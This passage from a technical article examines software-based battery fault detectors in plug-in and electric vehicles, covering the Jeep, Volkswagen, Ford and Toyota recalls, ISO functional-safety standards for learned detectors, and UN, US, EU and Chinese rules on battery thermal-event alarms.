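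The instructions don't specify what the diagnostic measures. Long rests at a high charge would suit a check for self-discharge, but three hours is short for that. In the earlier example of a 150 ampere-hour NCM cell, a 100-ohm short circuit would lower the voltage by only about 0.9 millivolts in three hours. The drop would be larger in a plug-in hybrid's smaller cells, but a mild short circuit could still go undetected.

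Dealers had the remedy from late February 2024. By July, FCA US knew of three fires in Wranglers with the new software, as well as fires in vehicles that the recall had not covered. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V720* (2025), FCA US called the software "ineffective at detecting certain abnormalities" in the battery. The company recalled almost five times as many vehicles as in the earlier recall and gave them a revised version of the software.

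The revised software also failed. By 13 October 2025, FCA US knew of 19 more fires, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V741* (2025). Nine were in vehicles with the revised software, and ten began in batteries with cells made outside the production range of the second recall. FCA US described the software in the same words as before. The third recall covers every 4xe the company had built.

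These missed defects were more dangerous than they would have been with no test. Before the repair, FCA US told owners not to charge their vehicles and to park away from buildings. NHTSA's *Important Expanded Jeep Grand Cherokee and Jeep Wrangler PHEVs “Park Outside” Recall* explains that a charged battery is more likely to catch fire than a depleted one. The precautions ended with the repair, so owners could again charge their vehicles fully and park them in a garage, even if the test had missed a defect.

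### The current Jeep remedy

The third remedy is another software update, followed by a new battery if the vehicle needs one. The update takes about two hours, according to FCA US's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*. FCA US has also extended the battery warranty, with no limit on years or mileage, for owners who see a warning related to the defect, which implies that the software keeps monitoring the battery after the workshop visit. But FCA US doesn't explain in its report to NHTSA how the new version differs from the two that failed, so outsiders can't judge whether it should work better.

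FCA US had repaired 216,477 of the 320,068 vehicles by the end of June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V741* (2026). There seems to be no public count of fires after this repair. *Jeep Wrangler 4xe Battery Fire Class Action Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026), updated in October 2026, still lists the third recall as the latest for the battery and mentions no fires in vehicles with the current software. Three lawsuits are pending, and no court has found the vehicles defective.

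The absence of a fourth recall is mildly encouraging. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V720* (2026) shows that 118,940 vehicles had the second version of the software by the end of September 2025. If repairs proceeded steadily within each quarter, those vehicles had accumulated about 68,000 vehicle-years with it when FCA US counted nine fires, or about 1.3 fires per 10,000 vehicles a year. Vehicles with the third version had reached about 69,000 vehicle-years by the end of June 2026, so if the third version were no better than the second, about nine of them should have caught fire by then.

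The lack of reported fires has other possible explanations. FCA US decided on the third recall almost four months after opening its investigation, so it may know of fires it has not yet reported. Some owners may also have kept taking the precautions after two failed repairs.

### Volkswagen: warnings found in hindsight

In January 2026 Volkswagen recalled 43,881 ID.4 electric cars that lacked its self-discharge detection software. Data from three failures in 2025 indicated that the software would have given advance warning, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V030* (2026).

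Volkswagen turned to the software after a long search for the cause of thermal incidents in its cars. In June 2025 its supplier, SK Battery America, examined modules from three incidents with CT scans and found nothing. In late September it took apart other damaged modules and found electrodes that had shifted out of place. It then rechecked the earlier scans and saw a shifted electrode there too. Volkswagen recalled the cars with suspect modules, but it had no clear cause for other incidents that did not fit this explanation, only evidence that some of the cars had shown signs of self-discharge.

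The three cases are useful evidence because they were real failures in customers' cars. They show that the cars' data contained a warning sign before the failure, and that software could find it without anyone knowing what had damaged the cell. Jeep's first remedy also came before the cause was known, but FCA US had not reported a comparable check on vehicles that had burned.

The filing leaves out most of what an operator would need to rely on the detector:

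- **Missed failures.** Volkswagen mentions other incidents for which the data were inconclusive, but not how many. With three such incidents, the detection rate could be as low as 50%. Even if the software had caught all of three independent failures, the 95% lower bound would be only 37%.
- **Lead time.** A warning one hour before a fire and a warning one month before it would both count as "in advance".
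- **False alarms.** The filing doesn't give the number of healthy cars that the software would have flagged over the same period.
- **Tuning.** Engineers may have adjusted the software after studying the same three failures, which would make the result less impressive.

False alarms may be less of a problem among the recalled cars than in an ordinary fleet. Volkswagen estimates that 1% of the recalled cars, or about 440, have the defect. A detector that found all of them and flagged 1% of the healthy cars would raise about 430 false alarms, so about half of its alarms would be real. In an ordinary fleet with a fault rate of 0.05%, about one in 20 would be real. If Volkswagen's estimate is roughly correct, diagnostic software is therefore easier to justify for the recalled cars than for a whole fleet.

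Volkswagen could test the software more convincingly by running one fixed version on past data from every ID.4 that still has usable records, including the cars that never failed. It could also compare fires per year on the road between earlier ID.4s and those with the larger battery, which have left the factory with the software since January 2024. The filing contains no such comparison, which would have to allow for differences in age and battery modules.

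Dealers check the battery's health when they install the software and replace any modules that behave improperly. Volkswagen can therefore find some defective modules straight away, without waiting for the software to raise an alarm.

### Ford and Toyota: a growing recall and a monitor that could stop the car

In February 2026, Ford recalled 24,690 Escape and Lincoln Corsair plug-in hybrids because a manufacturing defect could cause an internal short circuit. NHTSA's *High Voltage Battery May Short Circuit* (2026) shows that this recall expanded two earlier ones. While it was still developing a remedy, Ford told owners to charge to no more than 80% and use only the "Auto EV" driving mode.

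The filing shows that a carmaker's first list of suspect vehicles may be too short, as Jeep's was. A detector installed only in the recalled vehicles can't protect the ones left out. The filing doesn't describe a failed detector, so it isn't evidence of how well Ford's software can find bad cells. A charge limit can reduce the risk without anyone knowing which cells are defective, but it doesn't eliminate the risk and depends on owners following it.

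Toyota's June 2026 recall involved a different danger, in which the monitoring electronics interfered with the battery's control system. It covers 20,991 electric cars sold as the Toyota bZ, Lexus RZ and Subaru Solterra. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V393* (2026) explains that one chip in the battery's control unit controls the battery and another monitors it. The chips share some memory, and the monitoring chip can overwrite what the control chip has just written. If the memory then fails its check several times, the car shows a warning and shuts down the electric drive, possibly at high speed. The power steering and power-assisted brakes keep working.

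Toyota had discovered the overlap in August and September 2025 while testing a new plug-in hybrid. It decided that the electric cars were safe because their monitoring chips wrote to the memory at different intervals. In April 2026 it checked that decision against remote diagnostic data from customers' cars and found signs of the same malfunction. Bench tests then showed that a heavier load on the processor, for instance at a low state of charge, could slow the memory check enough for the conflict to occur repeatedly.

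Learned detectors that run in the vehicle add work to a processor that may also control the battery, so even a perfectly accurate detector could disturb the timing of another function. Developers therefore need to test the whole control unit under its heaviest load, as well as the accuracy of the alarms. Toyota's follow-up is a good example of how to do this after launch. The company had planned the data review in advance to reconfirm its earlier judgement, and it knew of only one possibly related warranty claim when it decided on the recall.

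### How the failures differ

| Failure | Where it happened | A check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew the cause | Jeep in 2023, some Volkswagen incidents | Take apart some packs that passed the test, as well as those that failed it |
| The detector missed some defects | Jeep twice, possibly Jaguar | Run the software on stored data from vehicles that burned |
| The software contained an error | Jaguar's files for 2019 and 2020 cars, Toyota's control unit | Feed simulated faults and heavy processor loads into the exact version that customers will get |
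| The car never received the update | Jaguar | Read the software version from the car before recording the repair as complete |
| The recall left out dangerous vehicles | Jeep, Ford | Investigate every battery fire in similar vehicles outside the recall |

A more accurate algorithm would have helped with only some of these problems. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the defects in the cars that have it. When FCA US counted the nine fires, about 77% of the vehicles in the second recall had the new software. At that coverage, the detector would find about 62% of the defects in the recalled group, and none in the vehicles outside it. Raising the detection rate to 90% would increase the share found in the recalled group to about 69%, while installing the 80% detector in every recalled car would increase it to 80%.

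An unknown cause is the most serious problem because it makes the others harder to find. Without knowing how a cell fails, engineers can't build a realistic test for the software or be sure which production dates to recall. They may learn that the software misses a defect only when another car burns, as happened twice to Jeep. Software can still be a sensible stopgap, but the carmaker should keep the charging and parking restrictions until it has better evidence that the cars are safe than a completed update.

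Learned detectors have a similar weakness. Engineers could retrain a detector after each fire it missed, but they could not conclude from a few new examples that the next version would recognise the remaining defects. They would also have to check that retraining had not made it worse at finding the faults it already caught.

### Why nobody knows how many fires the software prevented

The quarterly recall reports show how many vehicles dealers have repaired, how many the carmaker can't reach and how many it has removed from the recall, but not how many packs the software flagged or how many defects engineers confirmed. They therefore count a repaired vehicle the same way whether the software found a dangerous cell, missed one or checked a pack that had none.

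Comparing fire rates before and after an update is hard because there are so few fires. Before the second Jeep recall, FCA US had received 13 field reports in about six and a half months. If each was a fire in one of the 154,032 recalled vehicles, the rate was about 1.6 per 10,000 vehicles a year. With the second version of the software, the rate was about 1.3. That difference could easily be chance, and the figures are about as consistent with a remedy that prevented half of the fires as with one that prevented none.

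The comparison also mixes different conditions. Before the second recall, some of the vehicles already had the first version of the software, and their owners had already been warned once about parking and charging. The batteries were older when the vehicles received the second version. FCA US's fire reports may include vehicles outside the US, while the repair figures cover only the US recall.

Carmakers could get a better estimate by comparing updated vehicles with those still waiting for the update during the same months. This would remove the effect of the season and much of the effect of age. But owners who are waiting may have stopped charging, so carmakers would also need charging data to compare vehicles used in the same way. Otherwise, a detector that works might look useless because owners of updated vehicles had gone back to charging.

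Taking apart every flagged pack would at least give the detector's precision. To estimate how many fires were prevented, a carmaker would also need to know how often the confirmed defects lead to a fire. It can't ethically leave dangerous packs in customers' cars to find out, but it could charge and discharge some of them in a fireproof test chamber. The result would depend on how closely the test matched years of ordinary use.

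## What do engineering standards ask of a learned safety function?

A carmaker that wants its next battery detector to do better than the recall software can work from three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They are voluntary and set no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. The carmaker has to identify what harm the detector could cause, set requirements to match, and collect evidence that the detector meets them.

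### Malfunctions, weak designs and artificial intelligence

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers harm from electronics that malfunction, such as a broken sensor wire or the programming error in Jaguar's update. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a detector that mistakes a cold battery for a faulty one. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers wrong outputs and other errors of AI inside the vehicle, and concentrates on machine learning. Its draft abstract lists the quality and completeness of data, the system's architecture, testing, and the evidence for an overall safety argument.

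All three documents are due to change. ISO published the current edition of ISO 26262 in 2018, and the comment period for a working draft of the next one closed in March 2026. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and has registered a successor project. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, but the two successor projects listed for it have been abandoned. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and less settled than a full standard.

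### A missed defect can fall between the standards

ISO 26262 covers a fire only if malfunctioning electronics directly cause it, so it excludes a fire that starts in a defective cell. ISO/TR 9968 (2023), a technical report on applying ISO 26262 to vehicle batteries, addresses such fires through "protection functions", which are electronic functions that control a hazard from another source. A battery detector fits this definition, so engineers can analyse what happens if it breaks down, for example through a processor failure.

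A detector can work as designed and still miss a faint short circuit. *On-Board Implementation of Thermal Runaway Detection in Lithium-Ion Battery Packs* places the performance limits of learned detectors under ISO 21448. The standard fits well when a false alarm cuts the motor's power, because the detector itself causes the danger. But it excludes fire unless the function being assessed directly causes it, so it fits less well when the detector misses a defect and the cell causes the fire.

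ISO/PAS 8800 closes most of this gap for a detector in the vehicle. For a detector on a server, it covers the detector's interaction with the vehicle but not the model's development. Developers without more specific guidance may still use it as a reference for that development, and they should, because a missed defect is just as dangerous wherever the model runs.

### How a hazard gets its integrity level

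ISO 26262 grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous development, and hazards below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). Engineers rate each hazardous situation on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
- **Exposure** runs from E1, for very rare situations, to E4, for situations that take up more than 10% of the vehicle's operating time.
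- **Controllability** is C1 if at least 99% of people could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

A lookup table turns the ratings into a level, and the result is the same as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A hazard rated zero on any scale, such as S0 for no injuries, gets no level.

Exposure measures how often a car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, not how often the failure happens, so the rarity of battery faults does not lower the level. A car that charges in a garage every night gets E4 even if only one car in 2,000 has a bad cell.

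In *Safety Management of Automotive Rechargeable Energy Storage Systems* (Brewer, Nasser and colleagues, 2018), two teams rated the hazards of a generic vehicle battery using the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. The detailed ratings are in the appendices NHTSA published with the report. The table applies these ratings to four ways a detector can fail. The ratings for the missed fault and the false alarm come from the teams' scenarios, and the other two extend the same reasoning.

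| Detector failure | Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fault | Car charging in a garage at night, people in the house | S2 or S3 | E4 | C3 | C or D |
| Late alarm, after a cell has begun to burn | The same | S2 or S3 | E4 | C2, if the alarm wakes people in time | B or C |
| False alarm that cuts drive power | Fast, heavy traffic | S1 or S2 | E4 | C1 or C3 | QM or C |
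| Lost data or connection | Car charging in a garage without mobile coverage | S2 or S3 | E4 | C3 | C or D |

The two teams disagreed most about the loss of power. One assumed that another car was close behind at high speed and that fewer than 90% of drivers could cope, which gives level C. The other assumed a mild rear-end collision and chose QM because more than 90% of drivers could pull off the road. The standard defines "more than 90%" as controllability class C2, not the C1 the team chose, so the level should have been A. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings depend on the analyst's judgement and cite advice to choose conservative values when data are scarce. A carmaker's safety case should therefore explain each rating.

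The late alarm can get a lower level than the missed fault because it can act as a fire alarm. One of the teams rated a battery fire in a home garage at level B if a fire alarm would alert the household, and at level C otherwise. An alarm sent only to a sleeping owner's phone may not justify the lower level.

Lost data deserves more attention in a server-side detector than the teams gave it. In NHTSA's appendices, one team marked late or intermittent messages between the sensors and the BMS as "probably E0", meaning too unlikely to need a level. That may be reasonable for wires inside a pack, but not for a mobile connection, because a car can be out of coverage every night in the underground garage where it charges. The server must therefore treat "no recent data" as a separate state and never show such a car as healthy.

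### When the safe response to one hazard causes another

Once a hazard has a level, the engineers write a safety goal with the same level, usually that the hazard must not occur. They also define a safe state, which the vehicle must reach in time if something goes wrong. For a thermal event, Brewer and colleagues define the safe state as a disconnected battery with the cooling running, and estimate that the vehicle has 200 to 700 milliseconds to reach it after a system fault.

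Disconnecting the battery also removes drive power, which violates another of their goals. NHTSA's appendices list an unneeded emergency shutdown that stalls the car at speed among the unsafe actions. A detector that can open the pack's switches must therefore avoid both missed faults and false alarms, but lowering its threshold reduces missed faults at the expense of more false alarms.

The time limit also affects where a function can run. A server that receives a report every 10 or 30 seconds can't respond within 700 milliseconds, so the BMS has to handle sudden failures. The server should handle slow faults, where a delay of a few minutes makes no difference.

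### A detector that only advises

In the simplest design, the learned detector sends its alarms to a technician or driver, and fixed limits in the BMS still protect the battery. The on-board review describes this layered arrangement as common in practice. If the detector misses a fault, the battery has the same protection it would have without the detector.

The carmaker then mainly has to show that the detector can't weaken the fixed limits by delaying the protective software, overwriting its memory or changing its thresholds. These are ordinary ISO 26262 concerns, and engineers can check them with processor-load tests and injected faults without knowing much about how the network produces its output. This is even easier to show if the detector runs on a server and can't send commands to the car.

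But the fixed limits don't protect against every defect. In the earlier example, a 100-ohm internal short circuit lowered the voltage of a 150 ampere-hour NCM cell by about 7 millivolts a day and produced only about 0.14 watts of heat. The cell could stay within its voltage limits for weeks without getting close to a 70 °C temperature warning. By the time it crossed a limit, thermal runaway might already have begun. If nothing but the learned detector could have found the defect earlier, the fixed limits can't serve as its backup.

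Calling a detector "advisory" can hide this dependence. An advisory detector controls nothing in the car, but if a carmaker lifts a charging restriction because the car has one, a missed fault can leave the owner worse off than before, as in the Jeep recalls. The carmaker therefore needs evidence about missed faults whenever it relaxes a precaution because of the detector.

ISO/TR 9968 notes that a battery's safe thresholds can change as its mechanical and chemical properties change with age, so a BMS with fixed limits may monitor an older battery incorrectly. Engineers therefore have to test fixed limits on aged cells too, even though the rules are simple.

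### A detector that limits charging or power

A detector that acts by itself can help when nobody reads the alarm, for example at night. It also adds the hazard of an unneeded action, and how serious that is depends on what the detector may do:

| Permitted action | Result of a false alarm | Main additional evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the charge limit | Less range | How often it happens, and whether drivers could be stranded |
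| Reduce drive power gradually | A slower car, with time to pull over | Road tests of whether drivers stay in control |
| Disconnect the battery | Sudden loss of drive power | Very low false alarm rate in cold, old and hard-driven cars, plus an independent check |

The on-board review says that the industry typically requires a false alarm rate below one in a million for critical cut-off signals, but it doesn't specify whether that is per decision, per car each year or something else. A detector that makes a decision every second in a car driven for an hour a day makes about 1.3 million decisions a year. One false cut-off per million decisions would therefore mean more than one per car each year, which nobody would accept. One per million cars each year would be excellent, but showing it with 95% confidence would take about 3 million car-years without a false cut-off.

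A second check makes the requirement easier to meet. The review describes a two-chip design in which a powerful processor developed to ASIL B runs the learned model and a simpler one developed to ASIL D makes the final decision. Fixed rules on the simpler chip block any command that conflicts with physical limits. For example, they could keep a moving car's battery connected unless a temperature or pressure sensor confirms the danger.

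Such a check can stop a false alarm, but it can't raise an alarm when the learned model misses a fault. If it has to confirm every alarm, it will also block some correct ones, especially for early faults that only the model can detect.

Brewer and colleagues suggest graded responses, starting with an amber light, then reduced power, then disconnection and possibly an instruction to leave the car. If the car is unattended, they suggest sounding the horn or sending a message to the owner's phone. A learned detector could reasonably control the milder responses, including the charge limit, while fixed rules still control disconnection. This would reduce the risk in the garage without letting the model stop a car on a motorway.

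### What the safety case would contain

*Assuring the safety of rechargeable energy storage systems in electric vehicles* applies the ISO 26262 life cycle to a battery management system meant to prevent thermal runaway. A learned detector also needs an argument about its data and training. AMLAS, a general method from the University of York for assuring machine learning, divides that argument into six stages: scope, model safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

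The second stage turns a requirement for the car into one that engineers can test on the model. For example, "Warn the owner before a short circuit becomes dangerous" is too vague to test, but it could become "Flag a 100-ohm short circuit within seven days." In that time, the short circuit would lower the voltage of the example NCM cell by about 50 millivolts, but that of an LFP cell on the flattest part of its curve by less than 1 millivolt. The requirement would therefore be realistic for the NCM car but not for an LFP car that rarely charges close to full.

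For a server-side detector that can lower the charge limit of one NCM model, the safety case might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector finds at least 80% of developing internal short circuits at least seven days before failure, and flags at most 1% of healthy cars a year |
| Operating conditions | One pack design, a stated range of temperature and battery age, and at least one usable charging record in the past week |
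| Data requirements | Records from winter, fast charging and old batteries, with faults confirmed by opening packs |
| Test results | Detection rate, false alarms per car per year and lead times on cars not used in development, with confidence bounds |
| Monitoring in service | Monthly checks of inputs, alarms, inspection results and failures without an alarm |
| Control of updates | A fixed version number, repeated tests, a shadow trial and a way to restore the old version |

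The numbers are illustrative, but the case is worth writing because each one can turn out to be wrong. The operating conditions also need a rule for cars outside them. For instance, if a car has sent no usable charging record for a week, the carmaker could restore a lower charge limit or ask the owner to connect the car. Without such a rule, the claim implicitly excludes the cars the carmaker knows least about.

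A good safety case also lists the evidence that would undermine it. For the 80% claim, that could be a failed cell from a production batch missing from the test data. The engineers can then decide in advance how they would respond, instead of arguing after a fire about whether the case still holds.

### Monitoring for drift

A detector can get worse without any change to its software if batteries age, a carmaker changes cell supplier, or a BMS update alters the state-of-charge estimate the detector takes as input. Engineers call this drift. ISO 21448 (2022) includes a clause on the period after a function reaches its users, so safety work under the standard continues after approval for launch.

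Counting alarms can reveal one kind of drift. The earlier example fleet of 100,000 cars produced about 1,025 alarms a year, or 85 a month. If alarms were independent, a month would rarely have more than about 115 by chance, so 200 alarms in January would suggest that cold weather was causing false alarms.

The same count would hardly show a loss of sensitivity. If the detection rate in that fleet fell from 50% to 25%, the detector would find about 12 faults a year instead of 25, and the yearly total would fall from about 1,025 alarms to 1,012. Chance alone could easily change the total by 60, so the drop could go unnoticed.

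One remedy is to add a simulated leak to recorded data from healthy cars each month and count how many of those cars the current version of the detector flags. A fall from 80% to 50% on the same simulated leak would be a clear warning, though the test doesn't prove that the detector finds real faults. The carmaker should also compare every battery failure in workshop and fire records with the detector's output, and check how much incoming data lies outside the range of the training data.

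The on-board review recommends adjusting the detector's decisions to the battery's estimated state of health as the battery ages. This is sensible if the estimate is reliable, but Park and colleagues found that the state of health reported by cars could fail to reflect large differences in measured capacity. An adjustment based on a poor estimate might hide the ageing it was meant to correct for.

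### Controlling updates

Retraining may fix drift, but it also produces a new detector. Before release, the developers should test it on every confirmed fault in their records and explain any that the old detector caught and the new one misses, because the average score may not reveal them. They also need to add some new cars to the test set each time, because developers who keep reusing the same test data gradually tune the detector to it.

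Under the current working draft of ISO 26262, the safety work needed to alter an existing system depends on the size of the change. For a battery detector, correcting a spelling mistake in a warning message requires little new evidence. Lowering the alarm threshold requires new false alarm figures, and retraining the network requires repeating most of the tests. A change to the BMS software can matter as much as a change to the model, so it should trigger the same review.

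The new version can then run as a shadow trial beside the old one, and go to a small share of cars before the rest. The server should read the installed version back from each car to confirm that the installation worked. Remote updates also give attackers a way in, and someone who could change the threshold could switch off every warning in the fleet. For protection, the on-board review points to ISO 21434, the road-vehicle cybersecurity standard, along with authentication and encrypted connections.

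### Can the argument support a high integrity level?

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that evidence about an AI system can support "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". The on-board review, however, describes the opacity of deep neural networks as a barrier to certification, because engineers can hardly prove that a network will behave safely in untested situations. It also says that complex AI processors are difficult to qualify for the highest levels, so designers usually leave the final decision to a separate safety controller.

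A supporter of learned detectors could answer that no single component has to meet the whole requirement. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a demanding requirement between sufficiently independent parts, so a network developed to a lower level can work with a simple controller developed to a higher one. This is a good answer for false shutdowns, because engineers can analyse the controller's few rules completely, and healthy cars provide plenty of driving on which to test how often both parts would signal a shutdown by mistake at the same time.

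The simple controller is a poor safeguard against missed defects because it can't find them either. Two parts can share a requirement only if each can meet it when the other fails. An independent safeguard might be a periodic self-discharge test in a workshop, or a pack that keeps a fire in one cell from spreading.

An integrity level sets how carefully engineers must guard against design errors and hardware failures, but it doesn't measure how many faults a detector finds. A team could meet ASIL D in full and still produce a detector that misses half of the faults, as DyAD did at its cheapest setting. ISO/TR 9968 has a separate measure for this, diagnostic coverage, which is the share of an element's failure rate that a safety mechanism or protection function detects or controls. A safety case that gives only the integrity level omits this coverage figure, which matters most to the owner.

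On the published evidence, a learned detector could support a high-integrity argument against false shutdowns if a simple controller limits what the detector can do. No detector described so far has good enough results to meet a level C or D requirement against latent cell defects by itself. For those defects, a carmaker would do better to design a pack that reliably stops a single-cell failure from spreading. The team that rated such a failure level D assumed it could spread through the whole battery, and preventing that would reduce the harm from every fault the detector misses.

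## What do regulators require of battery alarms?

Most regulators want an alarm that warns people to get out of the car once a cell has begun to fail. The UN, US and Chinese rules set no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate, and they don't require a detector to find a defective cell days before it fails.

The same regulation often contains both a warning rule, which specifies when the occupants must be warned of the danger, and a containment rule, which specifies whether one failing cell may set the whole pack on fire.

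| Rules | When the alarm must come | How authorities check it | Must the pack contain the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, proposed change to Global Technical Regulation 20 | At least 5 minutes before fire, explosion or smoke endangers the cabin | Physical test or the carmaker's risk analysis | No, if the warning comes early enough |
| US, FMVSS 305a and Part 561 | When the battery is far too hot and the car is ready to drive | Documents, if the regulator asks for them | No pass mark, but the carmaker must document how it limits the spread |
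| China, GB 38031-2025 | Within 5 minutes of the start of thermal runaway in one cell | Test of the pack or the whole car | Yes, with no fire or explosion |

### The UN warnings

The UN's vehicle rules take two forms. A UN Regulation, such as Regulation 100 on electric vehicles, applies in countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before it goes on sale. A Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is a common text that countries can write into their own law. A draft of GTR 20, on electric vehicle safety, from UNECE (2017), the UN commission that hosts this work, already had headings for three battery warnings:

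- **Thermal event:** the battery is overheating.
- **Control failure:** the electronics that keep the battery within safe limits have stopped working properly.
- **Low energy:** little charge remains.

None of the three warnings covers a spread in cell voltages or a wrong state-of-charge estimate. The control-failure warning might apply if a learned detector in the BMS crashed, provided the carmaker counts the detector among the controls that keep the battery safe. It would not apply to a detector that runs normally but misses a bad cell.

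GTR 20 relies on documents for the first two warnings. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; FMVSS No. 305a Electric-Powered Vehicles* (2024), which turns much of the GTR into US law, explains that the experts who drafted the GTR found no objective test that would suit every battery design without restricting how carmakers build batteries.

The UN has since worked on a test for thermal propagation, the spread of thermal runaway from one cell to others. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR 20* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a proposal from March 2026. A carmaker could choose between a physical test and a risk-management route. In the test, a technician forces one cell into thermal runaway, for instance with a heater, nail or laser. On the other route, the carmaker documents the known risks and what it has done about them. Either way, the car would have to warn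 its occupants five minutes before fire, explosion or smoke endangers them in the cabin.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's vehicle forum planned to adopt the change in November 2026. Regulation 100 is also getting stricter. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R100* (2024) lists another series of amendments, on thermal propagation, as adopted.

The five-minute warning requirement makes sense as an evacuation rule, but if the pack delays the fire long enough, a detector can meet the requirement even if it detects nothing before thermal runaway begins.

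### United States: documents in place of a test

FMVSS 305a requires an audible and visible warning to the driver when a thermal event occurs. NHTSA defines a thermal event as a temperature inside the battery "significantly higher than the maximum operating temperature", and lets the carmaker set the exact figure. A latent 100-ohm short circuit would not meet this definition, because it would warm the cell's surface by about half a degree.

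The warning is compulsory only when the car is ready to drive, but most electric-car fires start at other times. Asia Economy's *Smart BMS Preventing Electric Vehicle Fires Applied to 25 Models This Year* reports that, of 156 electric-vehicle fires in South Korea since 2018, 103 began while the vehicle was parked or charging and 32 while someone was driving. The technology company Honeywell asked NHTSA to require a sound during parking and charging too, so that people could leave the building and move nearby cars. NHTSA replied that it had not proposed a warning for bystanders and that such a warning needed more research.

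NHTSA originally planned to test the thermal-event warning by forcing a real failure with a heater inside the pack that would reach 600 °C within 30 seconds. Carmakers objected that the test was dangerous and its time limits were arbitrary. Ford called it "unnecessarily destructive" because it would set off thermal runaway just to confirm that a light came on, and suggested sending the car an electronic signal instead.

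NHTSA dropped the test. Ford's concern about safety was reasonable, but its alternative, an electronic signal, would check much less. It can show that the warning light works and that the software responds to a high reading, but not that a sensor would register a hot cell at the other end of the module.

Carmakers must instead give NHTSA documents about the warning if it asks for them. Under a new regulation, Part 561, these must include:

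1. a diagram of the warning system;
2. an explanation of its parts and of the conditions that trigger the alarm;
3. results from the carmaker's own tests showing that the alarm goes off in a thermal event;
4. the outcome of a final internal review.

A separate set of documents covers the warning for failed battery controls. NHTSA estimates that a carmaker will need 17 hours per vehicle model to compile each set. The estimate covers only paperwork, but even so, a carmaker could document little in 17 hours about detection rates on confirmed faults, false alarms per car and lead times.

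NHTSA decided not to require a low-charge warning. Petrol cars are not legally required to have a low-fuel light, and the agency believes that all electric cars already warn of a low charge because customers want it. Nobody who commented on the proposal disagreed.

The US rules come closest to addressing latent-fault detectors in the documents they require on containment. Carmakers must describe how they reduce the risk that an internal short circuit in one cell causes thermal runaway, and that the runaway spreads, during driving, charging and parking. They must also describe any system that warns of thermal runaway before it occurs, and how that system detects the problem. NHTSA names diagnostics that detect a possible runaway in advance as one acceptable way to reduce the risk, alongside better manufacturing, heat sinks and wider gaps between cells.

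A carmaker can therefore include a learned detector in its safety argument, provided it describes how it checked that the detector works, or leave the detector out and rely on the other measures. Part 561 sets no minimum performance for either choice, so an acceptable file could include a detector that finds half of the faults or one that finds nearly all of them.

These requirements apply to light vehicles built from September 2027 and heavier ones built from September 2028, with an extra year for small manufacturers. A June 2026 amendment to FMVSS 305a only removed references to deleted parts of another standard (NHTSA, 2026).

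### The US duty to recall

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no authority approves the alarm before sale. The main check comes after sale, when a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, tell the owners and offer a free remedy, even if the vehicle meets every standard.

A vehicle without the required thermal-event warning would violate FMVSS 305a, and that alone would lead to a recall, but poor documentation may not. The carmakers' association Auto Innovators argued that reporting duties should not carry the same recall obligations as safety standards, and NHTSA moved the documentation requirements from FMVSS 305a to Part 561. The agency had noted before the move that the means of enforcement could depend on where it placed them.

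The duty to recall eventually covers latent faults, because a cell that may catch fire is a defect whatever the warning system does. But it sets no standard for the software a carmaker offers as a remedy. In the Jeep recalls, fires in repaired vehicles showed that the software was missing defects.

Under US law, a carmaker that complies with a federal safety standard can still be held liable in court for harm. NHTSA describes FMVSS 305a as a minimum and doesn't intend it to block stricter state liability law. A carmaker therefore can't assume that a compliant alarm will protect it if an owner sues over a missed defect.

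### European Union

The EU relies on the UN rules for battery alarms. A 2025 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes the UN regulations as binding on the Union and lists Regulation 100 among those due for amendment that March. A national authority approves each type of car against these rules, and the carmaker then builds every car to match the approved type.

The EU's AI Act adds few direct requirements for a detector built into the car. The Act has strict duties for "high-risk" AI, which can include safety components of products, but most of those duties don't apply directly to vehicles. Instead, the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. It is less clear how the Act applies to a detector that a fleet buys separately and runs on its own server, because the detector may not be a component of the car.

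EU law is more helpful on access to data. The Batteries Regulation requires the BMS to hold up-to-date information on the battery's health, and lets the owner, or a company acting for the owner, read it. However, this information is about lost capacity, and a cell with a mild short circuit may have lost hardly any. Park and colleagues found that the reported figure can also be unreliable.

The Data Act is broader and entitles users of connected products to the data those products generate. It covers data the manufacturer can readily obtain, which may not include every cell's voltage recorded as often as a detector needs. Neither law sets a performance standard for detectors.

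### China: no fire, but still an alarm

China's earlier battery standard, GB 38031-2020, mainly required a warning and allowed the pack to burn afterwards. According to drafting notes from the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers, the pack had to give an alarm signal five minutes before a spreading failure endangered the cabin.

The new standard, GB 38031-2025, adds a requirement that the pack must not catch fire or explode after one cell goes into thermal runaway (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Electric vehicles traction battery safety requirements*, 2025). The alarm must come no later than five minutes after the runaway starts. In a test on a whole vehicle, no smoke may enter the cabin before the alarm or in the five minutes after it. If the carmaker tests only the pack, it must supply documents showing that smoke would not endanger the occupants during that time.

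The Chinese and UN limits sound alike, but they count from different moments. Suppose thermal runaway in the first cell begins at minute 0:

| What happens | UN five-minute rule | GB 38031-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at minute 1, smoke in the cabin at minute 8, no fire | Pass | Pass |
| Alarm at minute 4, smoke in the cabin at minute 8, no fire | Fail | Fail |
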